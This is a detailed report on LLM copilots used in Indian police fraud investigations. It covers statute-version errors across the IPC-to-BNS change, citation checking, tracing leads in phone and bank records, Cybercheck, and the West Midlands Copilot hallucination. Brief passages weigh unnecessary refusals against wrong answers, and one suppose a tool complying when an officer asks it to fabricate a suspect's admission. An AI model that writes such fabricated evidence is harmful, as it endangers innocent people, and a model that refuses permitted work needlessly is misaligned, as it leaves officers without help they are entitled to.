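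For ordinary cheating, little changed except the section number, which used to be 420, Hindi slang for a swindler according to LawSikho. For personation, the choice of code affects the sentence. According to LawX's *Section 319 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, section 319 raises the maximum from three years to five, but India's constitution forbids a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the act. An FIR that cited section 319 for the June transfer would therefore overstate the possible sentence by two years. Section 66D of the Information Technology Act, quoted in full in a Parliament of India document, covers both transfers because that Act stayed in force.

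Procedure depends on a different date, when the investigation began. The police began Meera's investigation on 10 July, after the new procedure code had taken effect, so their notices to the banks should cite that code even for the June transfer. Section 531, which Nishith Desai Associates cite as the new code's repeal clause, preserves the old procedure only for matters already pending on 1 July. A copilot that applies a single date to the whole file will therefore cite the wrong law for either an offence or a notice.

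The second transfer is also open to argument, because Rohan began deceiving Meera in June. The offence was probably complete only when she handed over the money, on 3 July, but a prosecutor should decide that. Cross-references are another problem. Under a notification of 16 July 2024 in the Gazette of India (2024), a reference to the old codes in another Act or rule now counts as a reference to the new ones, but a keyword search for the new section number will miss that Act or rule unless somebody has recorded the connection.

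LLMs are bad at choosing which version of a law applies, even when they can tell the versions apart. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. China had replaced several civil statutes with a single code in 2021. All nine scored above 70 per cent on cases under the new code but below 25 per cent on cases under the old statutes, mostly because they applied the new code to old facts. Yet when shown a provision on its own, they identified its version 88 to 100 per cent of the time. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, a hint about the timing of laws raised the score on old-law cases from 24 to 42 per cent, which is still too low to rely on.

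In India the bias could easily run the other way, toward the IPC, which has more than 160 years of judgments and commentary behind it. Researchers' test material is old too. The examples from an Indian dataset in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) have IPC sections as the correct answers. Beed's DeepEye was trained on FIRs going back to 2017, most of which must have cited the old code. Whichever code a model favors, an ordinary rule based on dates can choose between them more reliably.

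### Recall, faithfulness and a complete list of offences

If Rohan pretended to be somebody else, Meera's file needs all five provisions in the table. Recall at k measures how many of the relevant passages a search puts among its first k results:

recall@k = (relevant passages in the first k results) / (all relevant passages)

If five provisions apply and the first ten results include four of them, recall at 10 is 80 per cent. The highest recall Zhao and colleagues report is 45.6 per cent at 10, rising to 63.1 per cent at 25. Low recall is a more serious problem for a first information report (FIR) than for legal research. Several judgments may support the same point and a lawyer needs only some of them, but each provision missing from an FIR is an offence that the police have failed to name.

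Faithfulness is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90 per cent. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) instead classify the whole answer as either grounded or not. Neither measure shows whether the answer is right. If the search returns only the IPC, an answer that applies section 420 to the July transfer can be entirely faithful to its source but wrong in law.

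The success rates of finding a provision and using it faithfully multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the search finds a given provision 90 per cent of the time and the model then uses it faithfully 95 per cent of the time. The chance of getting that provision right is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. The chance of getting five such provisions right is 0.855 to the power of 5, or about 46 per cent. To get all five right nine times out of ten, the system would need to get each one right about 98 per cent of the time.

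This calculation assumes that the rates are the same for every provision, that errors are independent, and that the system always fails when the search misses the provision. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because a single mistake, such as misdating the July transfer, would lose both BNS provisions. The chance of a fully correct list would be 85.5 per cent if errors on the five provisions always occurred together, and 27.5 per cent (1 − 5 × 0.145) if no two ever did.

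The assumption about missed provisions may be too pessimistic for some collections. In Butler and Butler's test, one embedding model retrieved the designated passage for only 52 per cent of questions, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 per cent correctly using that model's results. Other passages probably contained the answer too. The documents came from a handbook for judges, which is more likely than a statute to explain the same rule in several places.

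### How citations fail and what would catch the errors

A search can miss the right law because it matches the story instead of the legal issue. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asked about an ex-partner who kept coming back into the user's house, and two systems returned a judgment about police officers who had entered a murder suspect's trailer. A search can also retrieve the wrong document altogether. *Domain-Partitioned Hybrid RAG for Legal Reasoning* (2026) describes a design for Indian law that tries to prevent this by searching case law, statutes and penal codes separately.

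An LLM can rewrite the complaint as legal questions before the search. But *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) reports that its model produced different questions on each run, so the same complaint might retrieve different law each time. To reduce this risk for common frauds, lawyers can list the provisions that every such case must consider, and the copilot can load them whether or not the search finds them.

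A date filter deals with superseded law. Each provision needs a start date and, if repealed, an end date, and the software should retrieve it only if it was in force on the date of the alleged offence. Public data may not be complete enough for this. Hugging Face's *nyaya statute db*, a dataset of Indian statutes, gives each section's effective date but leaves blank the field for the provision it replaced. The IPC has to stay in the collection because it still applies to the June transfer. If the tool misreads 3 July as 7 March, the filter will exclude the code that applies, so the copilot should show the date it used beside each offence.

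A model can retrieve the right section and still misread it. Section 358 of the BNS begins by repealing the IPC, so a model might conclude that no FIR registered after 1 July 2024 may cite the IPC. But the next subsection preserves liability for earlier offences, so an FIR for one of those can still cite it. The copilot can make such a mistake easier to spot by showing the full section beside its summary, with a link to the official text at India Code. Unofficial pages are a poor substitute. IPC2BNS Converter's *IPC 420 → BNS 318(4)* matches the two sections correctly but says the maximum sentence increased, although it is seven years under both. A copilot with that page in its collection could repeat the error and cite the page as its source.

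A copilot can also make a true claim and cite a real section that doesn't support it. Suppose it writes that the BNS took effect on 1 July 2024 and cites section 1. That section only lets the government choose a date by notification. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2024) set the date in a separate document, which did not bring subsection 106(2) into force. Software can catch such mismatches by splitting the answer into single claims and testing each against the passage cited for it. Another LLM usually does the testing, so it needs to be evaluated too. Butler and Butler checked the model that graded their answers and put its accuracy at 99 per cent.

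Invented authorities, which have also appeared in a real police decision, are easier to detect. According to a primer from the Calcutta High Court, the BNS has only 358 sections, compared with 511 in the IPC, so a lookup would immediately reject "section 420 of the BNS". *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents for Chinese law, gives its agents a tool that returns the full text of any article they name. A copilot could automatically check every citation this way, including citations of judgments.

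But a citation can pass an existence check and still be wrong. If the copilot attaches the new number to the old code and cites section 318 of the IPC for Meera's June transfer, the lookup will find a real section, but that section made it a crime to conceal a birth by secretly disposing of the body. The software should also compare the section's title with the offence named in the draft.

A cited offence may also not fit the facts. Under section 66C of the Information Technology Act, identity theft requires the dishonest or fraudulent use of someone else's password, electronic signature or other unique identification feature. Section 66C looks plausible if the draft complaint contains the invented detail that Meera gave Rohan a one-time password, but nothing she has reported satisfies it. Section 66D requires personation as well as cheating. According to the explanation in LawX's copy of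 section 319, the personated identity can be imaginary. If Rohan used his own name and lied only about the app, he cheated Meera but may not have committed personation.

To address this failure, the copilot can list the elements of each offence, put the supporting fact and document beside each one, and leave a blank where it finds nothing. Calder and colleagues describe a similar task for English police, in which an LLM lists the "points to prove" that a witness statement does not cover.

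A copilot should refuse to answer a question that rests on a false premise, such as "Which section of the BNS covers the payment of 28 June?" when no section does. Das and colleagues tested questions of this kind. GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on the 13 in their main benchmark, but 31 to 32 per cent of its answers to a larger set written by a legal expert contained them. The 13 questions were evidently too few to reveal the problem.

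A copilot could refuse to answer when the date of an act is missing, when no passage scores above a set threshold, or when the passages do not support its draft answer. The instructions in *LexAgentHallu* are more permissive. After one failed retry, an agent may search the web or conclude from the information it has. An officer about to name an offence would be better off with no answer than with one reached that way. But an officer who gets too many refusals may turn to a public chatbot, so a force should count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers.

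### What tests have measured

Among these tests, Seo and Utsuro's comes closest to police use. Seo works at South Korea's Central Police Academy. Their system answers investigators' legal questions but does not draft notices or case files. It held 12,183 statutory articles and 10,707 criminal precedents from 1975 to 2023, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write the answers. The prompt required an answer, the relevant laws, related cases or examples, and further considerations.

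Seo graded the answers to 227 questions taken from legal manuals. The best version, whose prompt included five worked examples, got 140 right, or 61.7 per cent. Without the examples, it got 55.9 per cent right. Having the model write three to five extra search queries for each question made no real difference: the scores were 60.4 per cent with the examples and 55.1 per cent without.

The study's summary describes the system's use of legislation as highly reliable, with an error rate of 0.8 per cent. That figure covers only the errors in which the law was wrong but the answer and the precedent were right. In 51.9 per cent of the faulty responses, all three were wrong. Another 5.3 per cent had a correct answer but the wrong law and precedent, and in 1.5 per cent only the precedent was right. Altogether, the law was wrong in 59.5 per cent of the faulty responses.

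Precedents were wrong even more often, in 93.1 per cent of the faulty responses. Some of the case numbers did not exist, although the database contained more than 10,000 real ones. The prompt may have contributed, because it required specific precedents even when the search had not found a suitable one.

It is also unclear how many correct answers had bad citations. If one response made up 0.8 per cent of the faulty ones, there were at least 118 faulty responses, yet no version of the system got more than 102 answers wrong. The error analysis may combine several versions, or it may include answers that Seo marked as correct despite a false citation. If it includes such answers, 61.7 per cent overstates how often an investigator could have used both the answer and its references.

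Seo and Utsuro acknowledge that their single grader may have been biased and that the system could not track changes in the law. They also did not compare it with an ordinary legal search engine, so the study cannot show whether investigators would have done better without it. The models they used are now old, and a current one would probably score higher on the same questions.

A better-known Stanford study tested commercial legal research tools in 2024. Das and colleagues cite it as finding errors in about one query in six. Their earlier paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), gives a range of 17 to 33 per cent for specialised legal AI systems. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe products from two years ago.

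Das and colleagues still found many errors in 2026 when they tested eight combinations of search method and model on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the combination, between 8.3 and 48.3 per cent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Most faulty answers had only one. The best combination gave 14 faulty answers to 168 questions on the civil code, and 11 of them had a single unsupported claim. Their separate count of answers that contradict the evidence is hard to interpret. It is 16.6 per cent for that same combination, but only 8.3 per cent of its answers have any unsupported or contradicted claim, which is impossible if both counts use the same evidence.

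Zhao and colleagues found that, on Canadian case law, the retrieved documents did not support 8 to 29 per cent of claims. This share of claims cannot be compared directly with a share of answers. If every answer made ten claims and one was unsupported, the error rate would be 10 per cent of claims but 100 per cent of answers.

Butler and Butler tested retrieval systems on 100 difficult questions about the criminal law of the Australian state of Victoria. The share of correct answers ranged from 73 to 95 per cent, depending mainly on the embedding model, and poor retrieval also made fabrication more likely. With the best embedding model, 97 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers were grounded, compared with 82 per cent with the worst. The company that published the study makes the best embedding model, so an independent test would carry more weight. Even so, a force that buys a copilot should ask which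 search system it uses as well as which LLM.

None of these studies covers an Indian police copilot or the change from the IPC to the BNS. A force could test both at little expense by taking closed fraud cases with payments on either side of 1 July 2024, asking two prosecutors to list the applicable provisions independently, and comparing the copilot's list with theirs. Including some files with a misread date would show whether the copilot's date checks work.

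## How copilots suggest leads from phone, bank and internet records

Once the banks and phone companies have answered the notices in Meera Joshi's case, the officer can search their records for whoever calls himself Rohan. A copilot can do much of the searching and suggest whom to look at next. Its suggestion is harder to check than a cited statute, because there is no official text to compare it with.

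### What the records can show

The call detail records of Indian phone companies contain the subscriber's number, the identity numbers of the SIM card and handset, and location details, according to Gadgets 360. Fraudsters who talk through encrypted apps leave few traces in these call records. Police therefore increasingly rely on internet protocol detail records (IPDR), which describe internet sessions, according to Telangana Today's *How IPDR is transforming cybercrime investigations in India* (2026).

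| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Call detail records | Which numbers were in contact, when, and through which mast | Who held the phone, or what they said |
| IPDR | Which connection reached which service, and when | Who used the device, or what they sent |
| Bank records | Amounts, times, accounts, and the papers used to open them | Who controlled an account, or what a payment was for |
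| Open-source information | What somebody has published about a name, number or website | Whether it is true or still current |

The handset number helps when a fraudster changes SIM cards but keeps the phone, because the records then show two phone numbers with the same handset number. The location is approximate, because call records generally identify only the mast that carried the call, and a rural mast may cover several villages. A phone can also switch masts while its owner sits at home.

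According to Lim, MahaCrimeOS AI offers to gather open-source intelligence on a phone number. It might find an old advertisement that lists a name with the number. The officer needs the advertisement's date as much as the name, because phone companies reissue disconnected numbers and the name could belong to a previous customer.

### What ordinary code should do

Many questions about these records have exact answers. Ordinary code can find every number that appears in two sets of call records, add up the payments into an account and follow a transfer from one statement to the next. It gives the same result each time and can process a million rows without skipping any. An LLM reading the same rows as text may miss some or add them up wrongly, and the error won't be obvious from the total.

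Code can also produce a wrong total even when its arithmetic is correct. Meera's transfer of 350,000 rupees appears in her statement as money out and in the Bank B statement as money in. A program that adds up every row mentioning the transfer will report 700,000 rupees. A better program uses the reference number to match the two rows and counts the payment once.

Tracing money through an account also requires choosing how to divide mixed funds among later payments. Suppose the Bank B account already held 150,000 rupees from elsewhere when Meera's 350,000 arrived, and its holder then paid 200,000 to X and later 300,000 to Y. Arithmetic alone can't determine how much of Meera's money each received.

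| Tracing rule | Meera's money paid to X | Meera's money paid to Y |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Last in, first out | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| In proportion to the balance | 140,000 | 210,000 |

All three rows are correct. If the copilot reports only that X received 200,000 rupees of the victim's money, the officer cannot know that another rule would give 50,000 rupees. A police force and its prosecutors should choose the rule together and have the program print it beside the result.

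The police in the northern Indian state of Haryana are developing a tool for this kind of work. They say in a press release, quoted in Pillai's *Smart Policing*, that "AI-assisted Financial Trail Analysis" will help officers find related transactions and understand the "possible flow of funds". This wording rightly presents the tool's findings as tentative.

Research on digital forensics, the analysis of evidence from computers and phones, also favours having the model write code. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for using LLMs because digital evidence has become too large and varied for traditional analysis. *Scout* (2025), which proposes a framework for finding such evidence quickly, builds on an earlier study of ChatGPT by Scanlon and colleagues. Their preliminary findings cast doubt on using ChatGPT in forensics, because its developers had trained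 it to answer the user rather than to be accurate. The researchers still recommended it, under heavy supervision, for analysing logs and for writing search patterns and scripts.

Their doubts concerned an early version of ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable. The advice about scripts is less dated, because a colleague can still read a script, run it again and get the same result. However, that advice doesn't establish how good a copilot's leads are.

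A police force could measure how well a copilot suggests links by testing it on closed cases. Suppose investigators established 16 links between people and accounts, and the copilot suggests 20, including 12 of those 16. Its precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct, 12/20 or 60 per cent. Its recall is the share of the established links that it found, 12/16 or 75 per cent. A vendor that reports only precision could claim 100 per cent for a tool that suggests one obvious link and misses the other 15.

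### From a question to a suggested suspect

Suppose the officer in Meera's case has corrected the misread account number and date, and all three banks have replied. The officer asks the copilot which phone numbers connect the accounts. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a search program and fills in its settings. Here the settings are the three account numbers and the dates 1 June to 10 July.

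The program runs the search and returns the matching records. The account-opening forms at Bank A and Bank C give the same phone number, ending in 3318, and Rohan's number called it nine times in June. The model summarizes these rows, stating that the user of 3318 controls both accounts and was in regular contact with Rohan. It proposes requesting that person's call records and freezing their bank account.

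The forms and the nine calls come from the records, but the model inferred "controls". In this example the number belongs to Kavita Pawar, who repairs phones and fills in bank forms for customers for a small fee. She gives her own number when a customer has none. Rohan may have been asking about a broken screen, or she may recruit account holders for him, and the records fit both explanations.

The search also missed the Bank B account-opening form, which the account holder signed in May, outside the date range the model chose. That form gives a different phone number, which Rohan also called. A search program may also leave out records by returning only the first hundred matches, which a model can then summarise as if there were no others. The officer can catch both problems if the copilot shows the search settings, the number of records searched and the number returned, and links each sentence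 of the summary to the rows it is based on.

In Andhra Pradesh, a module called CognitiveNet AI analyses such records. ETV Bharat reports that it takes in call records, internet protocol detail records (IPDR), bank transactions, food delivery records and tower dumps, which list every phone that used a mast during a given period. The Hans India's *‘AI4AP Police’ launched on pilot basis* says only that the module is for "evidence-based investigation". ETV Bharat gives a sample output in which "the suspect spoke to three people" between 2 and 4 pm on 2 February, and location data showed him travelling from Vijayawada towards Guntur.

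This is easy to read but claims more than the records support. They show only that a phone attributed to the suspect connected with three numbers in those two hours and used certain masts in a certain order. Someone else may have been carrying the phone, and one person may own two of the three numbers. Inferring the direction of travel is reasonable if the masts lie between two cities but unreliable if they are next to each other.

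ETV Bharat doesn't explain whether code or a language model works out the calls and the route, and it gives no error rate. The New Indian Express reports that the state's police chief expects the whole set of modules to increase convictions. An increase would be a poor test of the leads, because better paperwork could also raise convictions.

### One login, two dates and 63 customers

Tracing an internet address depends on knowing exactly when it was used, and many platforms record times in UTC, the international standard. India is five and a half hours ahead of UTC. Suppose the platform that hosts Rohan's account reports a login at 18:45 UTC on 2 July 2024. In India, it was 00:15 on 3 July, the day of Meera's second transfer.

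If the copilot leaves "UTC" out of its notice, the internet provider will probably search for 18:45 Indian time on 2 July, five and a half hours too early. If the copilot converts the hour but not the date, the provider will search for 00:15 on 2 July, a day too early. Either search could return another customer's name.

Even the right time may not be enough to identify the customer. IPv4 addresses, the older kind of internet address, are in short supply, so many providers put a group of customers behind one public address. Their equipment tells the customers apart by port, a number from 0 to 65,535 attached to each connection. If a provider gives each customer a block of 1,024 ports and keeps the lowest of the 64 blocks for system services, 63 customers can share the address. Without the port number, the officer would then have up to 63 candidates for one login.

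The notice must also include the port at the customer's end. A platform's log may also contain port 443, which secure websites normally use at their own end. If a copilot copies 443 into the notice, the provider gets a number that matches every customer who was using a secure website.

A simple program can convert the time, print the original beside it and warn the officer if the customer's port is missing, so these steps don't need a language model. Some platforms don't record the port, and without it the officer may get a list of customers. The copilot should treat everyone on that list as a possible user and not label the first person a suspect.

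### Why a match does not identify an offender

Even a correct answer from the provider only identifies the internet contract holder. A relative, a lodger or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password may have made the connection. Like a mule account, a phone number may be registered to someone other than the fraudster, who can use stolen papers to register a SIM card. To connect Rohan's online account to a person, the police need further evidence, such as the phone itself or a camera image from a cash machine.

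Large searches also produce coincidences. Suppose two tower dumps, from masts near two cash machines that a fraudster used, contain 20,000 phones in total. A program looks for phones whose movements fit both withdrawals. It finds the fraudster's phone and wrongly flags only one innocent phone in every thousand. The officer still gets about 20 innocent phones along with the fraudster's, so each flagged phone has less than a 5 per cent chance of being the right one.

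An early suggestion can also distort the evidence police collect afterwards. If the officer follows the copilot's suggestion about Kavita Pawar, the next records to arrive will be her call records and bank statements. The case file will then contain more about her than anybody else, so later searches will return her name more often. Meanwhile, the bank may record over the camera footage of whoever withdrew Meera's money. Automation bias can make this worse, but even an officer without it would be working from a lopsided file.

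Before pursuing Kavita, the officer could send requests to preserve footage and logs for all three accounts. The copilot could also give an innocent explanation beside each suggestion and list the evidence that would show which is right. In Kavita's case, the shop's receipts might show whether the holders of the Bank A and Bank C accounts were ordinary customers.

### When a lead freezes an account

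Freezing accounts helps police recover money. The Nagpur bank clerk lost more than 3 million rupees, and Lim reports that police had recovered about 800,000 of it, roughly a quarter, from frozen accounts across the country.

Some people who receive stolen money have done nothing wrong. For example, the holder of the Bank B account may have paid Y, a jeweller, the 300,000 rupees for a necklace. Freezing Y's whole account could then stop the shop from paying its staff.

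In April 2026 the Indian government opened a channel for complaints about frozen accounts, but this doesn't show how many freezes were wrong. Nor does it show that AI was at fault, since the home ministry's figures for money under lien go back to frauds reported in 2021, four years before the Nagpur police got their copilot. Lim's article doesn't link any wrongful freeze to MahaCrimeOS AI.

A copilot could still add to the problem by making notices easy to draft. If every account passes money to three others, following the money for three steps from the first account produces 40 accounts (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). An officer who types each notice might stop after the first four, but software can draft all 40 in minutes. The accounts furthest from the victim are probably the most likely to belong to people like the jeweller.

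A bank can do less damage by holding only the disputed sum. For Y, that sum could be anything from 150,000 to 300,000 rupees, depending on the tracing rule. An officer approving the hold needs to see which rule the program used.

### Cybercheck's record

The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold American police Cybercheck, a tool that produced nearly finished leads but was not an LLM copilot. An investigator entered the basic details of a case and received a report placing a person's "cyber profile" (email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers) near a wireless device at a particular time. According to WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), the company claims that more than 700 algorithms do this using only public data. Its founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the process is fully automated.

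It is unclear how widely police used the tool. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. An NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says nearly 300 agencies had used it in nearly 8,000 cases by 2023, citing a court decision that relied on information from prosecutors. Multiple searches per case could explain the difference between searches and cases, but the number of agencies that had ever used the tool should not have fallen.

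The best-documented failure comes from Akron, Ohio, where gunmen killed a 20-month-old boy on 2 August 2020. Police obtained Phillip Mendoza's phone location data and Google's records of devices near the scene, and neither placed him there. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him at the scene with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent, but on 20 August, 18 days after the killing. A police employee had allegedly entered the wrong date.

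Cybercheck then produced a second report with the correct date but otherwise identical details, including the time of day and the wireless devices. A forensics company told an Akron court that such a repetition was "implausible", according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. Global Intelligence stands by both reports. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence two days before a hearing on its reliability. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, so the reports may have named the right man even if they were worthless as evidence.

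Nobody could retrace how Cybercheck reached its results, because it did not keep the supporting data. Mosher testified that storing everything it searched would take zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes). He also testified that only one of 2,900 location searches had put somebody in the wrong place. But when Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation followed up an email address from a report, the provider replied that the address had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, detectives visited a house where the software had located a router, but the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never had one by that name. Aurora police found Cybercheck useful in two of their five cases, although neither led to an arrest.

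Courts have ruled mostly on procedure, although a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to the AI Incident Database report. In Ohio, trial judges excluded the evidence after Cybercheck's maker withheld its software from the defence, but an appeals court reversed three of those orders in two decisions in September 2024. In *State v. Carr*, the court found exclusion too severe a penalty when the trial judge had not considered options such as postponing the trial to allow a subpoena (Sutton, 2024). In *State v. Rankin*, it reversed because the trial judge had tried to replicate the report himself with Google (Carr, 2024).

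Neither decision finds the software reliable, and the same court's rulings upholding convictions do not endorse it either. Flagg Lanzinger (2024), in *State v. Black*, assumed without deciding that Mosher's testimony was improper, then upheld a murder conviction on other evidence, including video of the car and the defendant's 19 months on the run. Flagg Lanzinger (2023) had also upheld a murder conviction in *State v. Mahdi*. According to WIRED, the defence had not challenged Cybercheck at either trial. In Texas, a hearing on the tool's reliability ended halfway through when the prosecutor withdrew the evidence. The report in that case relied on a wireless printer near the crime scene that nobody could find.

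Cybercheck's mistakes don't show how often an LLM copilot would be wrong. CognitiveNet AI works largely from records supplied by banks and phone companies, which an officer can check if the software keeps links to them. Cybercheck is a closer comparison for copilots that search public information, as MahaCrimeOS AI does, because web pages can change or disappear. These copilots should save a dated copy of every page they use to suggest a lead.

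Police may be unable to use even an accurate lead if it comes without its sources. Police in South Elgin, Illinois, were looking for an abducted girl when a Cybercheck report placed her and her mother in Oregon. WIRED lists this among the results that appear to have been accurate, but the report included no supporting evidence, so police could not use it to get a search warrant. The girl returned to her father in 2023, after a shop employee in North Carolina recognised her mother from a television programme.

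## Known and alleged failures in police use of AI output

The best-documented police failure with an LLM involved Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant, whereas Cybercheck was made for detectives. In September 2025 an intelligence manager at West Midlands Police in England used Copilot to find out when the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain, and it returned a match that never took place. Two further cases, both from Derbyshire Constabulary, are so far only allegations that detectives misused AI in criminal investigations.

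### False output, unauthorised use and fabrication

These cases involve different kinds of failure, and one can occur without the others, although news reports tend to call them all "AI misuse".

Output is false if the text is wrong, regardless of what the officer intended. Suppose the copilot in Meera Joshi's case writes that she gave someone her one-time password, which she never did, and the officer signs the complaint without noticing. The complaint is false, even though the officer used an approved tool for an approved task and meant no harm.

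Unauthorised use breaches the force's rules even if the output is accurate, as when an officer pastes Meera's bank statement into an unapproved chatbot and gets back a correct list of payments.

A lower hallucination rate would not prevent deliberate fabrication, because the officer intends the falsehood. Suppose the officer wants a stronger case against Kavita Pawar, the phone repairer, and tells the tool to write that she admitted knowing about the fraud. Unless the tool refuses, it will write the false admission, and a better model would make it more convincing.

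False statements, rule breaches and fabrication each require different evidence to prove. Comparing the text with its sources reveals a false statement, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Proving a breach requires the rules that applied at the time and a log of what the officer entered. For fabrication, the officer's prompts matter most, because the same false sentence could be a hallucination or something the officer asked for.

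| Case | False output | Breach of force rules | Deliberate fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, football report | Confirmed | Not established | Inspectorate saw no sign of malign intent |
| Derbyshire, criminal inquiry | Not established | Not established | Under investigation |
| Derbyshire, senior detective | Not among the published allegations | Alleged | Not among the published allegations |

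### West Midlands: a match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council and other bodies discuss public safety at large events, had to advise on the match. West Midlands Police had to tell the group how risky the match was.

The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, later traced the error in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who examine policing. According to Guildford (2026), the intelligence manager ran the Microsoft Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result the same day to the silver commander, the officer who plans the operation. The silver commander noted it in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented the result at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the strategy. The force included it in its written report to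 the safety advisory group in late October.

The report named West Ham United as the opponent and gave a competition and a date, 9 November 2023. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) confirms that there was no such fixture. Sir Andy Cooke, who headed the police inspectorate, and his team reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. One interviewee told them that the fixture came from Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

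Guildford's letter includes neither the manager's question nor the full answer, which would help explain the mistake. If the answer linked to a page about another match, opening the link would have exposed the error, and if there was no link, that was a reason to look further.

Later retellings have added errors. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", describes Microsoft Copilot as drafting the report, whereas Cooke and Guildford both describe a search. Thorne writes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the tool referred to disorder at an earlier match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, but the sentence Cooke quotes from the police report names West Ham and does not mention disorder.

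Several people could have caught the false match. The intelligence manager could have looked up West Ham's results for that season in a minute or two. The silver commander had seven weeks to check it between the email and the written report. Cooke found that some of the material in that report had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. He concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. But the intelligence structure might not have stopped this claim, since the intelligence manager had supplied it.

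Guildford told MPs that football officers across the country use a system containing intelligence reports on previous games, and that a search of it had found nothing relevant. An away match against an Israeli club in London only two years earlier would probably have produced a report, so the empty result was some evidence that there had been no match. The officer treated it as a reason to search elsewhere.

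### Three explanations for one error

The force took a long time to work out where the match had come from. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong" and the result of "some social media scraping". When Paul Kohler, an MP, asked whether the force had done an AI search and dropped the result into the report, Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

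On 6 January 2026 he gave a different explanation, saying that the force did not use AI and that an officer had "basically Googled" the question after the football system produced nothing. Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, asked whether that meant Google's AI function. He answered that, as far as he had been told, it was just a Google search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report.

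Three days later, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate, Guildford learned about the Microsoft Copilot search. He apologised to the committee and wrote that he had honestly believed the Google explanation, which others had given him.

That explanation may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Guildford later wrote that the Microsoft Copilot search was "in addition to" a Google search by the force's dedicated football officer. He did not say what the Google search returned. If it also returned the West Ham match, there may have been a second false source, or a single web page that led to both results. If it didn't, whoever briefed the chief constable had probably mistaken the Google search for the source of the error and stopped looking.

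Chief Constable Guildford learned of the search eighteen weeks after it was made. In that time the claim was copied from an email into a plan, a briefing and a report, and at some point the name of the tool was left out. If the silver commander's plan had named Microsoft Copilot as the source, Guildford might not have given Parliament two inaccurate answers, and somebody might have checked the match before the report went out.

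### How much the false match mattered

On 16 October, the safety advisory group advised cutting the Maccabi fans' ticket allocation to zero. The written report came eight days later, so the dates don't support the claim that a hallucination caused the ban. Cooke watched recordings of the group's meetings and found that the police briefing on 16 October had not contained the report's additional inaccuracies, which include the West Ham match.

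However, the false match was already in the silver commander's plan by then. Cooke reasons that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, so the false match could have influenced the police without anybody mentioning it to the group. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and its chair intended to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The game went ahead without away fans. The false match therefore helped to justify a ban that the group had already recommended, and nobody can tell whether either decision would have been different without it.

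A club's past match in London was weak evidence for a ban because it would show a commander very little about the club's supporters. Other inaccuracies in the report were much more damaging. The report accused Maccabi fans in Amsterdam of throwing innocent members of the public into the river. The Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had gone into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. West Midlands Police's own records put it at about 2,000, and the Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. The commanders thought they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris.

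Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and traced only one, the West Ham match, to AI. He blamed confirmation bias for the way the force presented the fans' behaviour. A reader of his letter could fairly conclude that the police had exaggerated most of the report without using AI.

The Home Affairs Committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) on 22 February. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that the MPs had found more inaccurate evidence originating from Microsoft Copilot. According to LBC, the committee also accused the force of failing to carry out "even basic due diligence" on key information. At least one of the other claims came from the tool, but it is hard to judge how many did because some of the MPs' evidence is confidential.

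On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that she had lost confidence in Guildford, quoting Cooke's criticism of the force's oversight and attention to detail (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*, 2026). Guildford retired two days later, and his acting successor apologised for failings that included the hallucination. The OECD reports that the force suspended Microsoft Copilot. Cooke also criticised late consultation with local Jewish residents, poor record-keeping and a weak command structure, so the tool was probably not the only reason for the chief constable's departure. The inspectorate's fuller study, published in September, called for a government review of public safety arrangements at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

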